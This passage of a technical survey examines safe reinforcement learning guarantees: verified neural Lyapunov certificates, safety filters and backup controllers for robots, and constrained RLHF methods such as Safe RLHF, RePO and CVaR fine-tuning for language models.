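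Li and colleagues also showed this with the cart and pole. When they omitted the second training stage, every run passed the trajectory test, but the gradient search found counterexamples in all of them. With both stages, every run passed formal verification. When they replaced their sampling method with random sampling, no run passed even the trajectory test.

### Closing the gap near the target

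The area around the target is hard for any verifier because V and V̇ both shrink to zero there. Interval bounds on either over a box near the target nearly always include zero, however small the box. A certificate that leaves this area out shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it settles there.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, closed the gap with algebra. They studied systems that are already stable near the target and need no controller. Their Lyapunov function adds a quadratic term to the squared output of a network, and they choose the quadratic term so that near the target

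$$\dot V(x) = -\alpha\|x\|^2 + \rho(x),$$

where α is positive and the remainder ρ shrinks faster than ‖x‖². If V̇ were −x² + 5|x|³ in one dimension, for example, it would be negative at every distance below 0.2 except zero itself. Limits on the curvature of the network and of the equations of motion give a radius within which V is sure to fall, and dReal checks everything outside that radius.

They applied this to two systems with two variables each. dReal checked small squares centred on points from a 50-by-50 grid. If a square failed, they removed its point and all points with a higher V, so that trajectories still could not leave the remaining set. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the learned region closely approximated the true one and was larger than the regions from two quadratic Lyapunov functions. They give no running times.

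Hu and colleagues also combined dReal with a separate argument near the target, and applied it to two three-variable systems, one chaotic and the other an iron ball held in the air by a magnet. Their argument requires an upper limit on the curvature of the controlled system, but they estimated this limit from the highest value among densely sampled points. A spike between those points could invalidate the estimate, as with the robot. For the chaotic system, the argument would still hold if the curvature were about eight times the estimate, but for the magnet it would fail if the curvature were 55% above the estimate. The argument near the target is therefore strong numerical evidence but not a formal proof.

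### Lyapunov functions with a built-in shape

A network can also satisfy some of the conditions by design, which leaves less to verify. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares several such designs. A control Lyapunov function is one that some available action can lower at every state except the target. In the most successful neural design, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), V always lies between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance from the target. V is therefore positive everywhere except at the target, and the verifier only has to check that it decreases.

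They divided the region into cells and used mixed-integer programming to bound the largest change in V within each cell. After certifying the training region, they checked successive rings around it until one failed verification. This can enlarge the certified region without further training. The table gives averages over five runs. The times include training, verification and expansion on an ordinary desktop processor.

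| Task, with two variables each | Lyapunov function | Certified area at first | After expansion | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| | Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 243 s |
| | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Following a circular path | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| | Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |
| | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

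Across the six designs tested, 59 of 60 runs produced a certificate within the 15-minute limit. A more flexible function did not always certify a larger area. On the circular path, the simple quadratic function's certified area after expansion was more than twice the PLNet's, and it took half the time. The pendulum task was fairly easy because the motor could exert about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

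These certificates leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they do not prove that the system settles exactly there. The networks are also tiny. Each controller has 177 parameters, while a Safety Gym policy has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone.

### Changing conditions and random disturbances

In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) trained controllers and Lyapunov functions that take a changing physical quantity, such as the weight a robot carries, as an extra input. They tested a pendulum whose motor varied between 20% and 100% of its full strength, and a quadrotor with six state variables pushed by a changing force in three directions. The method assumes that the controller knows the current motor strength or force.

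The results were not formally verified. The region contains the states where V stays below a limit for every possible value of the changing quantity, and current verifiers do not directly support this nested condition. Instead, a gradient search was run in each system. About 1% of the million states it found violated the required rate of decrease by more than a small tolerance. These roughly 10,000 states are counterexamples to the certificate as stated, although V may still have been decreasing at some of them, but more slowly than required.

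All simulated trajectories nevertheless converged, from a million starting states in the estimated region and another million in the wider training region. But every simulation of a given system used the same pattern of changes over time, so the tests provide much more evidence about different starting states than about different disturbances.

Random disturbances call for another kind of certificate, because an unlucky series of pushes may drive a system out of any region. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, require V to fall on average. Suppose this holds wherever V is below c₂, and the system starts at x₀. V equals c₂ at the moment the system leaves, and the average of V can't rise above its starting value, so

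$$P(\text{leaves})\,c_2 \le V(x_0), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(\text{stays and converges}) \ge 1 - \frac{V(x_0)}{c_2}.$$

A robot that starts with V = 1 in a region where c₂ = 4 reaches its target with probability at least 75%. This lower bound falls to zero at the edge of the region.

Noise adds a term to the average rate of change of V. In one dimension with V = x², that rate is 2x f(x) + σ(x)², where σ is the strength of the noise. If f(x) = −0.2x and σ(x) = 0.5x, the rate is −0.15x², so V falls on average. If the noise has a constant strength of 0.1, the rate is −0.4x² + 0.01, which is positive within 16 centimetres of the target. Su and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that the noise vanishes at the target, which is false for a robot that vibrates even at its dock.

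Su and colleagues used dReal to verify a noisy Van der Pol oscillator. A quadratic Lyapunov function covered the area near the target, and a neural one covered a larger area around it. To converge, the system must first reach the inner area and then settle from there, so the combined guarantee multiplies the two probabilities. If they are at least 80% and 90%, the system converges with probability at least 72%. The neural function certified a larger region than the quadratic function or a standard polynomial method. The example had only two variables, and Su and colleagues say that training and verification remain unsolved problems for systems with many variables.

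### What the certificate covers

A certificate applies only to one controller network and one Lyapunov network, with one model of the system's motion and one region of states. If an engineer retrains the controller, for example to suit a new wheel, the old proof no longer applies.

The model is often the weakest link. Let e be the largest error in the model's prediction of how fast the state changes. The true rate of change of V is then at most

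$$\dot V_{\text{model}}(x) + \|\nabla V(x)\|\,e,$$

so the proof survives if V falls quickly enough in the model to absorb the second term. Once retraining has removed the spike, the robot approaches its dock at 0.2 metres per second. Wheel slip that costs at most 0.15 metres per second leaves the certificate valid, but slip of 0.25 could push the robot backwards on a slope.

Hu and colleagues build such a margin into the verification. They assume that the equations of motion are a weighted sum of known terms, and they estimate the weights from noisy measurements. They require the decrease condition to hold for every set of weights consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the noise. With 50 measurements of a pendulum, each off by at most 0.01, dReal certified this stricter condition outside a small ball around the target.

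Their limit applies to the combined noise in all measurements, so it grows from 0.1 with 50 measurements to 0.45 with 1,000. More data can therefore make the condition harder to satisfy, although they still certified the pendulum with 1,000 measurements. The approach does not cover forces missing from the list of terms, and such a list could leave out effects like the wheel slip that probably made the Fetch robot wobble. The method also allows for noise during data collection but not while the controller runs.

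These controllers also take the true state as input. A delivery robot has to estimate its position from a camera or distance sensors, and a proof that assumes the true position is known does not cover errors in that estimate. Hu and colleagues leave controllers that use partial measurements to future work.

Rounding creates another gap, because the chip on a robot may calculate less precisely than the proof assumes. The controller for the chaotic system subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at the current state. If both are slightly above 1, 16-bit arithmetic can change each by about 0.0005. At the edge of the ball that dReal leaves out, the proof relies on V̇ being at most −0.0001. Hu and colleagues started training V from three times the squared distance. If V is still close to that function, one such error can change V̇ by up to 0.0003, which is more than the margin,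 so the proof no longer guarantees a decrease on that chip. An engineer could include a limit on the rounding error in e, or verify the rounded network directly, but either would make the condition harder to prove.

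## Methods that restore a guarantee, and what they assume

A verified certificate covers one finished network and does not apply during training, so several other methods aim for guarantees that hold while the policy is still changing. They replace the learned critic, whose errors undermined the earlier proofs, with something the designer supplies or assumes: a model of the robot's motion, a policy already known to be safe, or a limit on how irregular the environment can be.

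### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how well the policy has learned.

A shield is a filter for a model with finitely many states. To build one, a computer starts with all states except the failures. It deletes any state where every available action might lead to a failure or a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state. Suppose a steep ramp leads down to a canal, and the delivery robot can't stop or turn once it is on the ramp. The computer deletes the last square before the water, then the square above it, and so on up the ramp, so the shield keeps the robot from starting down.

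A control barrier function does the same job for continuous states. It is a function h that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The filter permits an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

so h can approach zero but never become negative. If the proposed action fails this test, the filter uses the closest action that passes. The safety layer of Chow and colleagues also makes the smallest sufficient change, but its test relies on a critic, while this one relies on equations of motion.

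The designer has to choose h so that some action always passes the filter. For a robot that must avoid walls, h can be the distance to the nearest wall minus the robot's stopping distance. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop, and the filter brakes before the wall is closer than that. If h were only the distance to the wall, the robot could be half a metre away at the same speed and still count as safe, even though it could no longer stop in time.

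Such a filter can fail if its model is wrong. On wet pavement the brakes might be only half as effective. The robot then needs 2 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second even though the filter worked as designed. An engineer can assume the weakest plausible brakes instead, but the robot then drives more slowly in dry weather too.

### A pendulum with a backup controller

Run-time assurance switches to a simple backup controller when the learned policy proposes something risky. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, applied it to a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. The policy chooses a torque and how long to hold it, from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds. Longer holds are better because they save computation and communication. Before each hold of length τ, the filter predicts the angle θ at the end:

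$$\hat\theta = \theta + \tau\,\dot\theta + \tfrac12\,\tau^2\,\ddot\theta_{\text{model}}.$$

If the prediction is more than 8.6° from upright, a standard linear controller takes over for 0.05 seconds.

The comparison method was a Lagrangian learner that was penalized for the same predicted violations but had no override. At its best checkpoint, the pendulum was beyond 8.6° in about 8% of steps. In the final model this averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points over three seeds, so one run must have broken the limit in more than 95% of steps and another in at most 16%. With the filter there were no violations and no loss of performance. The policy held its torque for 0.385 seconds on average, compared with 0.304 for the Lagrangian learner.

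Haroon and colleagues state that the zero follows from the construction of the filter, but their theorem shows only that the backup never raises a Lyapunov function, provided that the pendulum follows a linear model and the motor stays within its torque limit. The function combines angle and speed, so the angle can grow while the function falls, as they acknowledge. For example, if the pendulum is at 8° and moving outwards at 29° per second, even the motor's full torque can't prevent it from reaching 9.2° after 0.05 seconds. To rule this out, a filter would have to check that the backup could still keep the pendulum within its limit after the proposed action, as the robot's filter does by allowing for stopping distance.

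They also tested the filter with a wrong model. If the pendulum is 30% lighter than the model assumes, a torque of 1 newton metre makes the prediction wrong by about 6° over a 0.4-second hold, but by only 0.1° over a 0.05-second hold. Switching to short holds therefore limits the error. With the lighter pendulum, the backup took over in 30% of steps instead of none, and the average hold fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. Under a constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque, the backup took over in 89% of steps.

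Every episode in these tests ran to the end, but an episode stopped early only if the pendulum passed 60°. The published results for these tests don't include the share of steps beyond the 8.6° limit, so they show that the pendulum didn't fall over but not whether it stayed within the limit.

The backup controller can also be inadequate. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the linear model predicted that some deviations would grow by 19% at each step under it, so the theorem did not apply. The learned policy never triggered the filter in testing, and a Lagrangian learner broke no limits either. A controller with a formally verified Lyapunov function would be a sounder backup, at least within its verified region.

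### A statistical test for each update

A filter protects individual steps, but a budget on average cost applies to the whole policy, so a guarantee during training has to cover each policy update. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) calculate how small an update must be, and how many episodes it needs, to keep the next policy feasible.

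Let e be the current policy's average cost minus its budget, so that e is negative for a policy with budget to spare. Let g and b be the gradients of reward and cost. The method chooses the direction x closest to g that satisfies

$$\alpha e + b^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\|x\|^2 \le 0,$$

and changes the policy's parameters by hx, where h is the step size. The constant α controls how quickly the policy may use up its spare budget. The term with β allows for curvature, which CPO's linear approximation leaves out. If the cost gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the next policy's excess satisfies

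$$e_{\text{next}} \le (1-\alpha h)\,e - \frac{h}{2}(\beta - hL)\|x\|^2.$$

If the current policy is feasible and h is below both 1/α and β/L, neither term on the right is positive, so the next policy is also feasible.

In the earlier example, a step of size x changes the robot's average cost to 4 + 2x + 3x², and CPO's linear approximation lets the cost exceed the budget of 5. With α = 1 and β = 6, the new condition allows x to be at most 1/3, where the cost is exactly 5.

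In practice, e, g and b are estimates from a batch of episodes. The inequality usually leaves some room, which gives a safety margin M. The next policy is still feasible if the errors in the estimated cost and in its gradient are both at most M. For N new episodes, the cost estimate is accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$N \ge \frac{2\varphi^2}{M^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where φ is the largest amount by which one episode's cost can differ from the budget. A similar condition applies to the gradient, and together they make the next policy feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For the delivery robot, a 30-step trip can cost between 0 and 30, so φ is 25. The table shows how many trips the cost estimate needs, ignoring discounting.

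| Chance that the next policy is feasible | Trips with a margin of 1 | Trips with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,500 | 550,000 |
| 99.5% | 8,400 | 840,000 |
| 99.95% | 11,200 | 1.1 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trips, because the count grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Each tenfold cut in δ adds the same number of trips, about 2,900 for a margin of 1. To be 95% sure that all of 1,000 successive policies are feasible, the robot needs about 14,000 trips per update. A margin ten times smaller, however, takes 100 times as many trips. The best policy usually uses its whole budget, so as training approaches that policy, the margin shrinks towards zero and the required number of trips grows without limit.

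The gradient condition requires far more trips, because the number also grows with the number of policy parameters. Suppose a unit change in any one parameter changes the logarithm of an action's probability by at most 1. With a margin of 1 and a 95% chance of feasibility, the theorem requires about 20 million trips for a policy with 10 parameters and about 40 billion for one with 10,000. Fewer trips may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

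The method can reuse old episodes by weighting each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce the same actions. These weights can become very large. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, the general bound on a weight over 30 steps is 10³⁰. If the old and current policies' probabilities never differ by more than 5% in any state, the weight is at most 4.3, but the same guarantee still requires about 19 times as many old episodes as new ones.

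The theorem covers neural policies and does not require a critic, but it assumes bounded costs, a known limit L on curvature, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and a minimum probability for every action. Mestres and colleagues show that the method can, with high probability, return a slightly infeasible policy to feasibility, but not one that violates the constraints by a large margin.

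### Zero violation from a known safe policy

In a finite environment, an algorithm can keep the average cost of every policy it runs within the limit, with high probability, and still approach the best safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tasks with several kinds of reward. The algorithm estimates reward optimistically to encourage exploration and cost pessimistically to prevent violations. The gap between the returned policy and the best safe one, measured by a combined score for the rewards, shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

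The algorithm has to start with a policy that is strictly within its limits, and has to know that policy's average cost, because the unused budget determines how much it can safely explore. Suppose the delivery robot's designer knows that the detour costs 2 on average, but knows only that a trip by the shortcut can't cost more than 30. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its average cost is at most 2(1 − p) + 30p. With a budget of 5, it can safely try the shortcut on up to about 11% of trips. Once the data show that the shortcut costs at most 12, the share can rise to 30%. As the upper bound approaches the true cost of 8, the share approaches 50%, the most the budget allows.

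If the known policy used the whole budget, the robot could never try the shortcut. A wrong estimate of that policy's cost is also dangerous. If the detour really costs 4, trying the shortcut on 11% of trips could raise the average cost to 6.8.

Li and colleagues also relax these requirements. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it first has to search for such a policy, and the guarantee weakens to a limit on total violation that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Kitamura and colleagues give a similar guarantee for linear environments.

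"Zero violation" here refers to average cost. While the robot explores, a single trip on the shortcut may still cost 30.

### Certificates that allow some risk

Sometimes no policy can be certain to avoid harm, for example because a pedestrian might step in front of the robot. A barrier certificate can then limit the probability of harm. It is a non-negative function B of the state that is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state. Under the policy, it rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then

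$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

The argument is the same as Su and colleagues' for random disturbances, except that B may rise by up to c at each step. With η = 0.5, ν = 10 and c = 0.01, the limit is 8% for a 30-step trip. For 1,000 steps it is 105%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn B and the policy together without a model of the dynamics. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, to predict B after an action as a weighted combination of its values after similar recorded steps. They then add a margin for estimation error that shrinks as 1/√N with N samples. The guarantee assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are regular enough to fit the chosen kernel.

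A designer can't require a particular level of safety in advance, because the program calculates the certified probability of staying safe only at the end of training. In seven simulated tasks, that probability ranged from 57% for a car climbing a hill to 97% for a balancing pole. The certificate also doesn't protect the robot during training. The program corrects an action only when the robot is already in an unsafe state, and a four-legged robot had 105,113 violations in 600,000 steps. Its final policy had none in testing and earned about four times as much reward as the best of four Lagrangian methods.

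The certified probabilities may be too high. The theorem requires every state to have an action that keeps the average rise in B within c, so c has to be large enough for the worst state, but the published formula takes the minimum over states. The probability limit also holds only for a policy that chooses such an action at every state, and the learned policy may not. Majumdar and colleagues aim for 99.999% confidence, but their error margin of (1 + √10)/√N gives 99.3% under their own formula.

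### Updates biased towards safety

CPO can perform badly when the cost budget is zero. Suppose a robot's best route crosses a courtyard, but the robot sometimes drives over a flower bed there instead of going round it. Ideally, it would keep using the courtyard and avoid the bed. But CPO's recovery steps ignore reward and reduce cost as fast as possible, which also makes the robot enter the courtyard less often. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a small example of this kind in which CPO never raises the probability of taking the better route above its starting value, even with exact updates.

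One method requires each update to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the current cost is 4, the lowest reachable cost is 2 and the fraction is 0.75, the next policy must have a cost of at most 2.5.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest possible value, which is zero if any policy achieves it. The reward converges to the highest value that any policy with this cost can achieve. The theorem doesn't rule out violations during training, which they assume takes place in simulation or in another setting where violations do no harm.

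For a neural network, the program computes one step to increase reward and another to reduce cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 2, and the required reduction is 1.5. A mixture of one sixth reward step and five sixths cost step meets the requirement exactly.

With this approximation, the guarantee is only local. If the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, an update lowers cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. It also doesn't lower reward, as long as the cost step doesn't conflict with the reward gradient. The cost is no longer guaranteed to converge to zero, because the decreases can shrink too quickly. With sampled gradients, an update might not lower the cost.

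The experiments used Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero and five seeds per method.

| Task | Method | Episodes without any cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 13 |
| | CPO | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 |
| | CPO | 86% | −1.5 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these three methods to earn a useful reward in the Point Goal task, but almost a third of its episodes there broke the limit. Its average cost was 18, so the episodes with violations averaged about 56. This policy would still count as safe under the usual benchmark limit of 25 on average cost.

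### How the guarantees compare

The table lists what each theorem covers. The last column combines theoretical limits on reward with experimental results, so its entries are not directly comparable.

| Method | Guarantee | When it holds | Main assumption | Loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield or control barrier function | The system never enters a failure state | At every step | Correct model, safe start, and a safe action always available | Whatever only the forbidden actions could earn |
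| Backup controller (Haroon and colleagues) | The backup doesn't raise a Lyapunov function | Whenever the backup takes over | Linear motion and a motor within its limits | None on the pendulum, compared with a Lagrangian learner |
| Robust Safe Gradient Flow (Mestres and colleagues) | Average cost within budget, with a chosen probability | After each update | Known limits on curvature and enough episodes | May settle at a local optimum |
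| Zero-violation learning (Li and colleagues) | Average cost within its limit, with high probability | For every policy that the learner runs | Finite environment and a known, strictly safe policy | Shrinks as 1/√T |
| Kernel-based certificate (Majumdar and colleagues) | A limit on the probability of harm | For the final policy | Dynamics that fit the kernel, and a valid c | No theoretical limit; highest reward in four of seven tasks |
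| SB-TRPO, exact (Wagner and colleagues) | Cost converges to its minimum | In the limit of endless training | Finite environment and exact updates | None beyond what minimum cost requires |
| SB-TRPO, as run | Cost falls | At each update, until the cost gradient is zero | Exact gradients and small steps | 42% less than TRPO-Lagrangian in Car Circle |

An engineer can combine these methods, since a filter works with any policy. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment because none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. For example, an engineer could train a delivery robot with SB-TRPO in simulation and then add a filter based on stopping distance. The guarantee against hitting walls would come from the filter and depend on its model of the brakes.

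A rise in the filter's override rate can also be a sign that the model is wrong. On the pendulum, the rate rose from 0 to 30% of steps when the model's mass was 30% too low. But a low rate doesn't prove that the model is right, because a filter whose model overestimates braking power will intervene too late and too rarely.

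## Cost constraints in the training of language models

Developers of language models use the same constrained optimisation as roboticists, but they train a separate neural network to compute the cost. They do this because the harm in a written answer cannot be counted directly, unlike the steps a robot spends on obstacles.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The episode ends when the answer ends. The policy is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability.

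Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's comparisons between answers. It then fine-tunes the language model to score highly on that reward model, with a penalty for differing too much from the original language model. A single score works badly for a request such as "How do I become a serial killer?", where a refusal is harmless but unhelpful.

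### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) split this score in two. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Pairs of workers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

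The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the cost of y₁ above that of y₂. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

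Ideally, the cost would be at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost d instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The Lagrange multiplier λ changes according to

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\lambda\,(J_c-d),$$

where J_c is a moving average of the cost and α is a step size. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises by about 5%. Cost has a share of λ/(1 + λ) in each update of the language model, and reward has the rest.

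The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the researchers generated answers with the latest model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the data.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. These results reflect the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. In a more specific comparison, judged by GPT-4, none of seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same searches as the training prompts, so the harmful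 share could be higher under a new kind of attack.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

The robot's cost is never negative, so a limit on its average also limits how often high costs occur. Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so negative costs can offset high ones and keep the average within the limit even when high costs are frequent. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

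Suppose a language model answers three prompts, and the limit on average cost is 0. The table shows two ways to meet a limit. The last column uses the rectified cost, which is C if C is positive and 0 otherwise.

| | Cost at the start | Average cost limited to 0 | Rectified cost limited to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | −4 | −7 | −4 |
| Advice on sleep | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Picking a neighbour's lock | 8 | 8 | 0 |
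| Average cost | 1 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Average rectified cost | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

The model can meet the average limit by making its bread recipe even more cautious while still explaining how to pick the lock. A stricter limit of −3 wouldn't prevent this, because the recipe's cost could fall to −16. The rectified cost doesn't fall when the recipe becomes more cautious, so the model can reduce it only by changing the lock-picking answer.

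Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) trains on reward alone for answers with a cost of zero or less. For the others, it also penalises cost, with a weight λ that rises in proportion to the average rectified cost and never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most zero for every answer if λ can grow without limit, but the program caps λ. A language model also gives every possible text some probability, so it can't meet the requirement exactly if any text has a positive cost.

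RePO was compared with published Safe RLHF and SACPO models that also started from Alpaca-7B. SACPO trains directly on people's preferences, for helpfulness and safety in turn.

| Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
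| RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |

The Safe RLHF model had an average cost far below zero, yet even the cost model rated 9% of its answers unsafe. RePO did best with both judges, but the cost model is a less independent judge of RePO because it also supplied the training signal. The two evaluations used largely different prompts, so the 39-point gap between their results for Safe RLHF does not directly measure the cost model's errors.

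### Limits on the worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues used CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, as the training objective instead of setting a cost budget. They started from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and trained it on whole batches at first, then gradually narrowed the batches to the worst answers. Both measures give the model successful answers to learn from, which pure CVaR training tends to discard.

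They trained GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J to continue hostile film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments in a non-toxic one. With GPT-2, the method scored better than ordinary RLHF overall, and its advantage was clearest on the most hostile prompts. High scores don't guarantee sensible text, though. In one published example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the high-scoring continuation calls the acting fantastic.

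CVaR computed over a whole batch can also miss rare failures. If 5% of prompts are hostile, the worst 5% of answers may all be replies to them, which leaves out an occasional harmful reply to an ordinary question. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR separately for each prompt. Its model also takes the tail fraction as an input, so a medical service could choose 1% and a creative-writing tool 50% without retraining. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this performed about as well as training a separate model for each fraction.

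They prove that training converges to a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement. Another of their theorems covers tail fractions between those used in training, but it assumes that the model is close to the best possible at the training fractions, which convergence to a stationary point does not establish.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. It ranks each model's costs from lowest to highest, measures the improvement at each rank, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero. If the required amount is 10, a model can pass by lowering 95% of its costs by 11 while raising the worst 5% by 50. The paper's guarantee therefore requires that no rank gets worse, which the constraint doesn't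 ensure. Other versions give more weight to the highest costs.

The version weighted for CVaR gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The advantage nearly disappeared on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases, more harmful in 24.9% and equal in the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

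### A statistical test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final test. Training uses a stricter limit than the real one, so that the model is likely to pass. The test then calculates an upper confidence bound on average cost:

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

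where C̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over m answers, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 answers and 90% confidence, the upper bound is −0.3 and the model passes. With 100 answers, the bound is 0.8 and the model fails, even though its mean cost is the same.

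By the theorem, the algorithm has at most a chosen probability, here 10%, of returning a model over the limit. This holds if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable assumption for large samples, and if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials, the algorithm never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the 10% claim. However, every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the test rejects models over the limit.

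The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model, so very safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. The meaning of the limit is also uncertain because this cost model was trained only on comparisons, without safety labels. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave every comparison unchanged, but it could push a language model that met the limit over it. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to fix the position of zero.

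### Multipliers and proofs in newer methods

Many developers now fine-tune with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. It generates several answers to a prompt and standardises their scores within the group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) shows that this standardisation can distort the effect of a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose reward and cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Standardising reward minus λ times cost then divides it by √(1 + λ²), so doubling λ from 3 to 6 raises the weight on cost only from 0.95 to 0.99, while the weight on reward falls from 0.32 to 0.16. With several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes the weights on reward and the other costs. Standardising reward and cost separately before combining them avoids this rescaling, and it made constraint enforcement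 more stable in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, used this method with a limit on failures to escalate urgent cases. The researchers capped the multiplier on this limit at 6 because it would otherwise have grown large enough to destabilise training. They note that the capped method can't guarantee that the agent meets the limit, and they report measured safety levels instead.

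*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence to the best policy that meets the limits, for conversations with no fixed length and without fitting a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the stricter goal that, with high probability, every policy run during training meets the limits, including the slightly altered policies tried to collect feedback.

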